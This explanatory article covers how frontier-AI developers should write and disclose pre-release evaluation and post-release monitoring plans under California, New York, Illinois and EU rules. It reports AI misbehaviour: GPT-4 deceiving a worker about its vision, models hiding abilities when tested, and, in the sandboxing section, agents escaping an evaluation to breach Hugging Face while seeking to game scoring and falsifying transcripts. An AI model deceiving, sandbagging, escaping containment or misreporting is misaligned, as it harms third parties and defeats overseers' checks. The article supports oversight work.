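# Disclosing evaluation and monitoring plans for frontier AI to regulators and the public

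## What evaluation and monitoring plans are

An evaluation plan sets out which tests an AI model will undergo, how testers will score them and what will follow from each result. The developer writes it before anyone has seen a result. A monitoring plan lists what the developer will watch for while outside customers and its own staff use the model, and how it will respond to each finding. The debate over such plans concerns the most capable models, which developers and lawmakers fear could contribute to deaths or damage on a large scale. Governments mostly require other documents, and outsiders usually have to work out from those how a developer meant to test a particular model.

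### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses "frontier model" for the most capable of these. That definition is too loose for a statute, because companies must be able to tell whether the rules apply to them, so legislators set thresholds for the computing power used in training. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model is a "large frontier developer", and has heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. European Union law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training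 took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Counting operations is simple but crude. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety rules for these models assumed that the rules would bind 5 to 15 companies, but warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years. The count can also miss dangerous models, because a model may need less computing to become capable of catastrophic harm as training becomes more efficient, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California's legislators, pointed out. California's Department of Technology must therefore advise the legislature every year on whether to change the definitions.

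What developers test for follows largely from the idea of catastrophic risk. In California's definition, which New York and Illinois adopted almost word for word, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to be of a listed kind:

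- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

European rules add harmful manipulation of people to the risks that a developer must always assess.

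The committee's analysis gives early examples of the behavior that worries testers. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students with chatbots got past the safeguards, identified four potential pandemic pathogens and obtained protocols for making them, all in less than an hour. In a test of OpenAI's GPT-4, the model tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website, and told the worker that it had impaired vision. The MIT exercise is evidence of what chatbots would explain, but much weaker evidence of what a novice could do in a laboratory. It also does not show how much the chatbots added. California's definition excludes information available in similar form from other public sources, so a useful test has to compare people who have the model with people who have another source, such as a search engine.

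Testing before release cannot reveal all of a model's effects, because they depend partly on how the model is deployed. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), part of a code of practice for developers, extends risk assessment to the software that others may build the model into and the computing power available when it runs. A customer who connects a model to new tools may give it abilities that the testers never saw. Some harms appear only in wide use, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that even perfectly designed safety policies would not prevent all of them. Developers also have a practical reason to plan monitoring in advance. The code notes that by the time a developer learns of a serious incident, the records of what led up to it may be scattered, overwritten or lost.

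The risk can begin before release, because a developer may already be using a powerful model heavily inside the company. The state laws cover that internal use too.

### Framework, plan and report

Take an invented company, Alder, that is preparing to release a model called Alder 3.

Alder's *framework* is its standing policy for all its models. It sets thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which Alder commits to add safeguards or hold a model back. Suppose a model reaches one threshold if it gives people without specialist training substantial help in making a biological weapon. Alder commits not to release such a model until safeguards reliably block that help. The framework also specifies who decides and how often Alder reviews the policy. It does not mention Alder 3, and "substantial help" could mean many things.

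Alder's *plan* specifies how the threshold applies to one model, Alder 3. In March, before testing starts, Alder writes that 60 biology graduates will do a set of planning tasks, half with Alder 3 and half with only a search engine. Graders will not know which group produced each answer. If the group with the model scores at least 15 points higher, Alder will treat the threshold as crossed. After release, Alder will screen conversations for certain kinds of request. If it confirms ten cases in a week, it will refer them to a named safety officer within a day, and the officer may suspend accounts or switch off a feature.

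The *report* follows in June. The group with the model scored 11 points higher. Alder judges that the threshold has not been crossed and releases Alder 3 with its ordinary safeguards.

Readers who have only the June report must trust that Alder's mark was always 15 points. The report could look exactly the same if Alder had started with 10 and raised the mark after seeing the scores, or had run three other tests and left out the worst. Readers can check by comparing the report with the March plan.

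Real documents do not always fit these categories. A company may put detailed test procedures into its framework, or describe in a report the monitoring it still intends to do. Here, a text counts as a plan, whatever its title, if it concerns a particular model and the developer wrote it before knowing the results.

### What the current laws require

None of the three US state laws on frontier AI requires a separate evaluation or monitoring plan for each model. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and, at or before each release, a transparency report that summarizes the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model, can serve as the report. New York's law, as set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026),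 has the same structure but requires developers to describe their practices "in detail". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) follows California's wording, and its framework requirement starts in 2028.

Companies largely decide what their evaluation and monitoring plans contain. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 sets no particular standards for what developers disclose, so each developer chooses its own thresholds. Once a developer has published them, however, California law requires it to comply with its own framework.

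Europe comes closer to requiring a plan. Its code of practice is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company which follows it complies with the EU AI Act. Signatories must adopt a framework that describes "implemented and planned" measures. They must specify when in a model's life they will run additional, lighter tests, such as after a certain amount of training or when more users gain access. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, considers the tiers critical because a developer must define them in advance and so cannot adjust its risk tolerance just before a release. The company then compiles a Model Report for each model, justifying its judgment that the risks are acceptable. But the framework's description of planned measures need only be "high-level",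 and it covers all the company's models together.

The table sets out how far these documents take an outsider who wants to reconstruct the plan for one model.

| Part of the plan | Where to look | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and scoring | The framework, for the general method; the report, for a summary of the assessments | Which tests the developer chose before it saw results |
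| Results that lead to safeguards or delay | The framework, for thresholds and the matching safeguards | Which score on which test counts as reaching a threshold |
| Monitoring after release | The framework, for how the developer identifies and handles serious incidents | Warning signs, alarm levels and deadlines for this model |
| Monitoring of internal use | The framework, for the general approach; confidential summaries to a state office | Nearly all the detail, as far as the public is concerned |

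Developers also change their frameworks. In California, a developer has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. It may therefore release a model before publishing a new threshold, and anyone reconstructing a plan needs to establish which version of the framework applied when testing began.

### How the rules came about

Companies wrote frameworks before any legislature required them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI later published its Preparedness Framework. Several leading developers also promised the US government that they would report what their systems could and could not do. But as of mid-2025, fewer than half of the companies in a review cited by CSET had reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The legislatures of California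 and New York both said they were stepping in because the major developers had adopted frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early design for a reporting system in which developers send different information to different recipients. Only governments would receive details of how a company builds its models, including current and upcoming training runs. Governments, independent experts and other developers would receive risk assessments from before and after release, evidence of dangerous capabilities, descriptions of safeguards, and accounts of incidents, including near misses. Developers would have to share their own safety information to receive that of other developers.

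Kolt and colleagues acknowledged that reports could expose commercial secrets, damage reputations or help malicious actors, and that a duty to disclose test results might deter some developers from testing rigorously. Their remedies included anonymous reporting and legal protection for companies that report in good faith. The proposal mainly covered results and existing practices. It left open whether a developer should report a fixed number of days before release or when a model reaches some level of capability, so it fell short of a scheme for filing plans in advance. The reports also would not have gone to the general public. The state laws instead provided for publication to everyone and confidential reports to a state office, but not for exchange among developers.

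SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, would have gone further than anything now in force there. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training a covered model, assess the model before release, keep the results and hire an outside auditor. The public would have seen redacted records, and the state attorney general could have demanded the full versions. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk.

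Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that developers should adopt safety protocols, but objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked three academic and policy leaders to study the question. Their working group's report, which Bommasani and colleagues published in June 2025, took no position on any bill. It recommended "trust but verify", with more disclosure by companies and more independent checking of what they disclose.

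SB 53 became law that September. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) describes it as the first state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. It hardly answers the objection about size, since it too applies only above a compute threshold. The larger change was to developers' obligations, as the new law relies on disclosure and does not ban releasing risky models. Late amendments weakened the verification part of "trust but verify". Legislators dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and they moved assessments of internal use from public disclosure to confidential summaries for the state.

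Other governments acted at about the same time. The European Commission published its code in July 2025. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect that August, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, effective January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it was the first state to require independent audits, a requirement California had dropped.

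### The decisions that remain

A company in Alder's position still has to decide how precise its March plan should be. A vague plan is easy to follow but nearly impossible to check, while a precise one may commit the testers to a method that turns out to be poor. The company also has to decide whether to file the plan with a regulator before testing or hand over only the results. A regulator that wants plans early needs staff who can judge them.

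Deciding what to publish is harder. If Alder publishes the plan in March, outside researchers can point out a weak test while there is still time to fix it. But publishing the exact tasks could let someone train a model to pass them, and publishing details of the monitoring could help people evade it. The state laws let developers make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

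If Alder redacts too much or departs from its plan, a regulator, court, auditor, researcher or employee might have grounds to object, but few of them can compel it to answer. In Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties over a missing or noncompliant document, and the act gives private citizens no right to sue.

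## What a pre-deployment evaluation plan should contain

The European Commission's code of practice contains the fullest official list of what a developer has to decide about its tests. The code does not call for a separate plan, but a company that must report how it scored a test has to choose a scoring method anyway, and it can record that choice before testing starts.

Other documents supply detail that the code lacks. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts and proposed 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. A follow-up, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared three developers' reports with these criteria, partly to identify which criteria companies would find hard to meet. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives advice on tests that software can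 score. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States.

These standards are new and incomplete. STREAM covers only the clarity of a report, so a company could meet every criterion while reporting on a bad test. The network's guidance leaves out studies with human participants and most issues specific to testing agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps on their own. NIST, the US standards agency, sought comments on a similar draft until March 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge.

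### Risk scenarios and thresholds

Testers cannot choose a test until they know whom they are worried about and what that person would need from the model. A plan that promises only to "assess biological risk" could be met with almost any biology quiz. The code has companies write scenarios for each risk but lets them decide how much detail to include. McCaslin and colleagues want each scenario to specify the kind of attacker, the route to harm and the model ability that would make the difference. In their example, a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree tries to make a dangerous pathogen. Specialized laboratory technique is a major barrier for many such people, so the worrying ability is giving PhD-level advice on technique that a novice can follow. Testers should therefore set problems in laboratory troubleshooting and compare the model with science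 students.

The plan should also set out its thresholds, which the code calls tiers. The code requires companies to define tiers by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Companies have struggled to make their thresholds measurable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria borrowed largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

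Those scores are harsh for a young field, and they measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. A framework also has to cover models that do not exist yet, so some vagueness is reasonable. Vagueness is much harder to excuse in a plan for one model. Alder's plan defines "substantial help" in advance as a 15-point gap between the two groups of graduates. If it only repeated the phrase from Alder's framework, the testers would have to decide what it meant after seeing the test scores.

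For each test, the plan should explain what a low score and a high score would mean, because a single number may not make clear how much the test can show. McCaslin and colleagues separate scores that "rule out" a dangerous ability from scores that "rule in" one. They imagine a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert-level ability, because answering such questions is much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A model that scores higher might have that ability, but the developer needs a harder test to find out. Under STREAM, a report must also disclose whether the developer chose these score ranges before or after running the test.

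### Why each test bears on its threshold

Nobody can test directly whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so a developer has to explain in its plan why each test is a good substitute. Giving a benchmark's name and number of questions is not enough. Alder would have to explain why planning tasks are a fair measure of help with a biological weapon, and state what they leave out. The graduates in its test never enter a laboratory, so a high score could not show that they would succeed in one.

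Multiple-choice questions can contain clues to the right answer, and McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that scores on them may correlate poorly with scores on open-ended questions. If a model's training data includes a public test, the model may score well because it has seen the questions before. Developers can reduce that problem by keeping questions or answers private, but this makes the test harder for outsiders to judge.

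Tests can also become saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the test no longer distinguishes between them. The top may be well below 100%, since some widely used biology tests seem to contain errors that cap the score. A saturated test can't help rule out danger, because the model will pass it and the developer will learn only that it needs a harder one. A good plan therefore lists the previous model's score on each test and names the test to run next if Alder 3 exceeds the mark. Without a follow-up, a developer under deadline may be tempted to dismiss a high score by saying that the test was too easy.

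The code also requires some open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behavior without a fixed list of tasks. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. A plan can reserve staff and days for this search and name the person who decides whether a surprising result calls for a new formal test, even though developers cannot predict what the search will find.

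### Which versions of the model to test

A developer normally trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and may add filters that block them. If testers examine only this finished version, a low score could mean that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that safeguards hid it. The difference matters because users find prompts that get around safeguards, customers retrain models until they stop refusing, and thieves may steal a version without safeguards.

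In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) reviewed company disclosures and found that developers rarely tested models both with and without safeguards. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous abilities only with safeguards. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of its Claude models without explaining how often it still refused, and did not report results with safeguards on. Meta's account of its weapons testing for Llama 3.1 was a single sentence. OpenAI's report on o1 did compare results with and without safeguards.

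The team, from the research organization FAR.AI, then tried to show what the comparison adds by testing four models from 2024. It had no access to versions without safeguards, so it used accuracy on about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions as a minimum estimate of each model's underlying ability. These questions test dangerous knowledge but look harmless enough that the models almost never refused. To measure the safeguards, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a filtering model classed as unsafe, and used an automated grader to judge whether each model complied.

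| Model | Accuracy on the chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 have similar accuracy, but o1's compliance is similar to that of Claude and Gemini. A developer needs both results to see that o1 is capable but has safeguards, so its safety depends on preventing theft of the model and retraining by customers. The researchers offered two accuracy limits as illustrations. GPT-4o would need better safeguards before release if the limit is 60%, but all four models might be fit for release if it is 80%.

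These results are weak evidence about the models. With only 39 requests, the difference between 10% and 15% is about two answers, and answering chemistry questions is much easier than building a working weapon. The case for testing both ways does not depend on these results. The best objection to testing both ways is that a developer needs only one convincing argument for safety, and if a model cannot do anything dangerous, it hardly matters whether it refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal tests on a harmless model show whether the safeguards will be ready for a dangerous one. This is a good reason to run the tests, but it does not justify delaying the harmless model.

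The final version of the European code adopts their position. Model Reports must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from a "fully elicited" model, meaning one whose full ability testers have tried to draw out. Where appropriate, evaluation teams must also get the version with the fewest safeguards. Alder should therefore list both versions of Alder 3 and identify each by date. If it keeps training the model after the tests, it should estimate how much the released model has improved. It should also apply its threshold to whichever version scores higher, because removing a model's refusals can damage its other abilities, and McCaslin and colleagues note that models with safeguards have sometimes done better.

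### Drawing out the model's full ability

A model's score depends heavily on how hard testers work to raise it, through better instructions, more tools, extra training or more computing time. This work is called elicitation, and doing it poorly may be the easiest way to make a dangerous model look safe, whether or not anyone intends to. The code requires testers to match at least the effort of the attackers in the risk scenario and the tools that the model's ordinary users are likely to have. The phrase "standard prompting" is too vague to be useful, so Alder should list the methods it will try, the computing budget for each task and the point at which it will stop, for instance when two further weeks of work have added less than two percentage points to the score.

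Elicitation can also fit the test too closely. If testers adjust their instructions until the model does well on particular questions, its score no longer reflects how it would do on new ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. It recommends three separate sets of tasks: a handful to explore with, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. Under this rule of thumb, a developer that wants 100 tasks in its final set would need between about 330 and 500 altogether.

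Some models recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, perhaps by hiding an ability. Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and report how often they occur. But a model may notice a test without mentioning it, and measuring that is still an open research problem. The plan should specify how testers will search for such remarks and what share of affected runs would make a result unusable. It might also require a second run with the most obvious cues that it is a test removed. The safety margin should account for any remaining doubt.

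Models can also score too high by finding the answers online or exploiting a fault in the scoring. Testers should cut off internet access unless the task needs it and read some of the transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did. A program can scan the rest if people have checked its judgments on a sample.

### Scoring, sample size and the pass mark

When people grade the answers, McCaslin and colleagues want the report to give the graders' qualifications and how they resolved disagreements. The report should also say whether the graders knew which answers came from a model. When an AI model grades the answers, testers should compare its marks with experts' marks, because automated graders have favored models from their own family. If a developer reports that a model scored "above the human average", readers can't interpret the result unless they know who the humans were, how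 the developer recruited them and what tools they had.

The plan must also specify how to score repeated attempts. Suppose a model breaks into a simulated network once in ten tries. It scores 10% if the rule averages all attempts and 100% if the rule counts the best of ten. The choice should depend on the scenario. Averaging is appropriate when an attacker has a single chance, and counting the best attempt is appropriate when an attacker can try repeatedly at little risk.

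The number of tasks deserves more attention than it usually gets. Suppose that Alder has a second threshold, for cyberattacks, which Alder 3 reaches if it can complete 20% of a certain kind of simulated intrusion. It completes 12 out of 100. Alder wants to know its true rate, meaning the rate it would achieve on an unlimited supply of similar tasks, and 12% is only an estimate of that. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval. With *n* tasks, it contains every possible true rate *r* that lies close enough to the observed rate:

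|observed rate − *r*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)

For 12 successes in 100 tasks, the interval runs from about 7.0% to 19.8%. Six successes in 50 tasks is also 12%, but the interval is wider, from about 5.6% to 23.8%. If Alder's rule is that the upper end must stay below 20%, the model passes with 100 tasks and fails with 50.

If Alder had left the rule open, it could have picked whichever reading suited it after seeing the result. Comparing the plain 12% with the threshold would pass both tests, while using the interval would pass only the longer one. To prevent this, the plan should state the number of tasks, the type of interval and the pass mark. By the formula, the upper end of the interval is below 20% only if the observed rate is below 0.20 − 0.784/√*n*, which is 12.2% for 100 tasks and 8.9% for 50. So Alder can write in March, "We will run 100 tasks with one scored attempt each,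 and 13 or more successes will count as reaching the threshold."

| Tasks in the final set | Most successes that still pass | Chance of passing if the true rate is 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 (8%) | about 27% |
| 100 | 12 (12%) | about 58% |
| 200 | 28 (14%) | about 84% |
| 400 | 64 (16%) | about 99% |

The last column shows why a developer should do this calculation, known as a power analysis, before it decides how many tasks to use. With 50 tasks, a model that is comfortably below the threshold would still fail the evaluation about three times in four. The rule counts uncertainty against the developer, which gives it a reason to build larger tests. The opposite rule, that a model reaches the threshold only when the lower end of the interval exceeds 20%, would reward small tests, because a model could succeed at four out of ten tasks and still count as safe.

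Running 100 tasks five times each shows how much the model varies between attempts, but it is no substitute for adding tasks, because the 500 runs are not 500 independent tasks. NIST has used data from 22 AI models to show that generalized linear mixed models, which can account for differences in task difficulty, often measure uncertainty more precisely. Alder could use such a method if it names the method beforehand. These methods cannot correct for poor elicitation or a badly chosen test, because their uncertainty intervals cover only chance variation.

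### Who tests, with what access and for how long

The code requires a company to use outside evaluators as well as its own team, with two exceptions. A company may do without them if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. It may also do without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. If Alder promises only "review by external experts", it could start looking too late, so its plan should give the date its search begins.

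External evaluators often have little time to test a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most tests. More time lets evaluators adapt their methods and rerun tests that failed for technical reasons, but it also occupies the developer's staff and can delay a release.

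The code does not specify exactly what access is "adequate", and Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. The lowest, which they consider suitable for minor updates, lets evaluators send the model requests and read its answers, but gives them little information about how it works. The middle level, meant for significant jumps in ability, lets evaluators see some of the model's internal workings and gives them substantial information about it. The highest lets them examine all of its internals and retrain it. The paper links these levels to the code's different standards of good practice, but this is the researchers' own interpretation, and the AI Office may disagree.

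Deeper access lets evaluators catch more of a model's dangerous abilities and avoid some false alarms, but it also gives more people the means to leak secrets or misuse a model that lacks safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with access controls and confidentiality agreements like those in other industries. For each outside team, the plan should state the model version, the level of access, the background information and the number of working days. It should also leave enough time between the last result and the release for the findings to affect the decision.

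### Isolating the test environment

Good tests are themselves hazardous because testers remove a model's safeguards, give it tools and plenty of computing time, and ask it to do something dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation under roughly these conditions when its agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

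OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found weaknesses in an internal service that the test environment relied on, and used it to exchange messages and reach the outside world. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat to pass it. These figures are approximate because METR, an independent evaluator, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts and did not have records of all the activity.

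The European code mentions isolation in its security appendix, as a way to stop a model from copying itself out of the company. The appendix on evaluations asks only for appropriate security when testers receive deeper access. A developer that drafted its plan from the evaluation appendix alone could easily settle for promising that "tests will run in a secure sandbox", a computing environment sealed off from everything else. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the incident, so Alder's plan should assume that its own sandbox may fail.

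- **Reachable systems.** The plan should list every service that the test environment can contact, including internal ones that seem harmless, and say who will try to break out before the real test begins.
- **Tasks that can be solved.** No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from that group. Testers should check that each task has a solution, and give the model a way to report that it is stuck.
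- **Live monitoring.** OpenAI had systems that read its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but they were not running on this evaluation. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved the system using what it had learned from the incident.
- **A rule for stopping.** A security tool had raised an alarm on June 27, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

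A written plan would not have revealed the unknown flaws that the agents exploited, but a stopping rule might have made the June decision less dependent on the judgment of whoever was on call. The code forbids companies from storing or analyzing test runs by outside evaluators without the evaluators' express permission, so Alder needs to agree on security monitoring with them before they start.

Isolation also keeps the scores meaningful, because if agents share discoveries, their scores cannot show what one agent could do alone. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, so an evaluator who relied on those records might have misread what happened.

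### The decision rule and the safety margin

Under the code, a company may go ahead with a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess the risk again. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks give companies more discretion than this. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", and often did not make clear who would make the final decision. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, so the standard could fall for every company at once.

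Alder's rule should state what the company will do in response to each result and who decides. If Alder 3 completes 13 or more of the 100 intrusions, the company will not release it until outside testers have failed to get past its new safeguards in another round of tests. The head of safety decides whether that condition is met, and the head of product cannot overrule the decision. If a result is late, the company delays the release. Alder also has to say how it will combine several tests of the same ability. False alarms become more likely if a high score on any one of five tests is enough to trigger the threshold. But if high scores on all five are required, a dangerous model can pass because one test was too weak to detect the ability.

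The code also requires a safety margin but doesn't specify its size. The margin has to allow for weak elicitation, for safeguards that people may get around and for improvements after the test. The Wilson interval covers none of these, so Alder needs a further allowance. Alder might estimate from its earlier models that better tools could add five percentage points to the success rate before its next assessment. It would then compare the upper end of the interval with 15% instead of 20%, and 12 successes in 100 would no longer be enough to pass. Five points may turn out to be a poor guess, but readers can challenge a stated figure, which they can't do if a developer says only that it has been "conservative".

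### Recording what changed

Tests rarely go exactly to plan, because software fails, tasks prove faulty or graders drop out. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats preregistration as best practice, which means agreeing on the method and getting it approved before the testers receive the model. It still allows testers to refine their methods if they document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. They should also record the date of each change and whether the person who approved it had already seen any scores.

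The rule for discarding faulty tasks can decide the outcome. Suppose Alder 3 completes 13 of its 100 intrusion tasks. The upper end of the interval is 21.0%, so the model has reached the threshold. The testers then discover that six tasks were faulty, including two that the model completed, and discard them. With 11 successes in 94 tasks, the upper end falls to 19.8%, and the model passes. The six tasks may really have been faulty. To guard against wishful thinking, the plan can have someone who does not know the results decide which tasks to drop, and require Alder to report the score with and without them.

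Testers should also keep the inputs and outputs of every test. The code requires a Model Report to include all results that bear on the risks and to explain how the company ran and scored each test. It must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can form its own view. The plan should specify how Alder will draw the samples, since staff who choose by hand may favor flattering ones. Five samples help a reader understand the tasks, but they are too few to check a score. If a model completed 12 of 100 tasks, five random samples would include no successes about half the time. The AI Office can ask for more, which Alder can supply only if it has kept complete records.

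## What a monitoring plan should contain

In June, Alder judged that Alder 3 was fit for release with its ordinary safeguards. Alder's monitoring plan should explain how the company would find out if that judgment was wrong or later became wrong.

Developers have less guidance for monitoring than for testing. In 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops with federal staff and about 200 outside experts, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) reports that workshop participants lacked trusted standards and often did not know what to measure or what to do after finding an anomaly. The European Commission's code of practice lists monitoring methods and sets some deadlines, but it leaves sample sizes and alarm levels to each company.

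### What to watch

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, ranging from whether a system still works to how it affects society. A plan for catastrophic risk can be narrower and should start from the same risk scenarios as the tests.

Alder tested whether its model helps novices make biological weapons, so it should watch for people who try to get that help. Reviewers need a written definition of such an attempt, with examples of what does and doesn't qualify, or they will disagree about ordinary biology questions. Alder should also watch for new abilities, for instance by rerunning part of its intrusion test every month and before it gives the model further training, new tools or more computing time. To check whether its safeguards are failing, it can keep a set of known attacks and record what share the safeguards still block.

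Near misses are easy to neglect, so the plan should tell reviewers to record them. The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. For example, Alder 3 might give a user most of a dangerous protocol before the user loses interest. The code does not require a separate report of near misses, but it does treat them as possible grounds for redoing the risk assessment. Without a record, Alder may never learn that it had those grounds.

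A monitoring plan should name the risks to track and the level at which the developer will act on them. Stelling and colleagues found a framework that listed "unexpected post-deployment usage patterns" as a key risk to track but set no such level.

### Where the information comes from

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes three kinds of monitoring data: how customers integrate and use a model, how people use the applications built on it, and what harm or incidents follow. A developer can log requests to its own servers, but it often depends on other companies to learn what happens in their applications. If it lets people download the model, it may see almost nothing of how they use it.

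The code suggests collecting user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels, paying bug bounties to people who find flaws, and searching public forums and known malware. To track serious incidents, a company must also review sources such as police and media reports, and tell users and customers how to report problems.

Each source has gaps. Participants in the NIST workshops warned that most users ignore pop-up surveys, that those who answer tend to be unhappy, and that incident tracking depends heavily on news coverage. A bug bounty can prove that a safeguard has a hole, but not how many people exploit it. A filter's log records only what the filter caught. The plan should therefore specify what each source is meant to show, who reads it and how often.

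Outside researchers can fill some of these gaps. Under the code, a company must offer an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to the model's written reasoning if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. As with testing before release, the company is exempt if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. It must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, and it may use their results only to assess and reduce risk.

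The company also may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing private data. Evaluators must follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws, but the company may not delay or block their publications for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. It may hold them back longer only in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase the risk.

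Six weeks is often enough to repair a filter. The exception is more worrying, because the company is the first to judge whether it applies. Alder's plan could name who decides on extensions and require a written reason and an end date for each. It should also replace "adequate number" with a figure.

### How many conversations to examine

Suppose one in 100,000 conversations with Alder 3 is a serious attempt to get help with a biological weapon, and reviewers read 300,000 conversations chosen at random. If they recognize every case, they can expect to find three, and they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they miss half the cases, that chance falls to about 78%.

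The calculation needs the number of conversations *n*, the true rate of misuse *r* and the share of cases that reviewers recognize *d*:

chance of at least one sighting = 1 − (1 − *r* × *d*)^*n* ≈ 1 − e^(−*n* × *r* × *d*)

| Conversations reviewed | Chance if reviewers recognize every case | Chance if they miss half |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 300,000 | 95% | 78% |
| 600,000 | 99.8% | 95% |

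If reviewers miss half the cases of misuse, the effect is the same as halving the sample. This matters most when they find nothing. If Alder reports no misuse in 300,000 conversations and its reviewers would have caught every case, readers can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. With reviewers who miss half the cases, readers can be fairly confident only that it is below 1 in 50,000.

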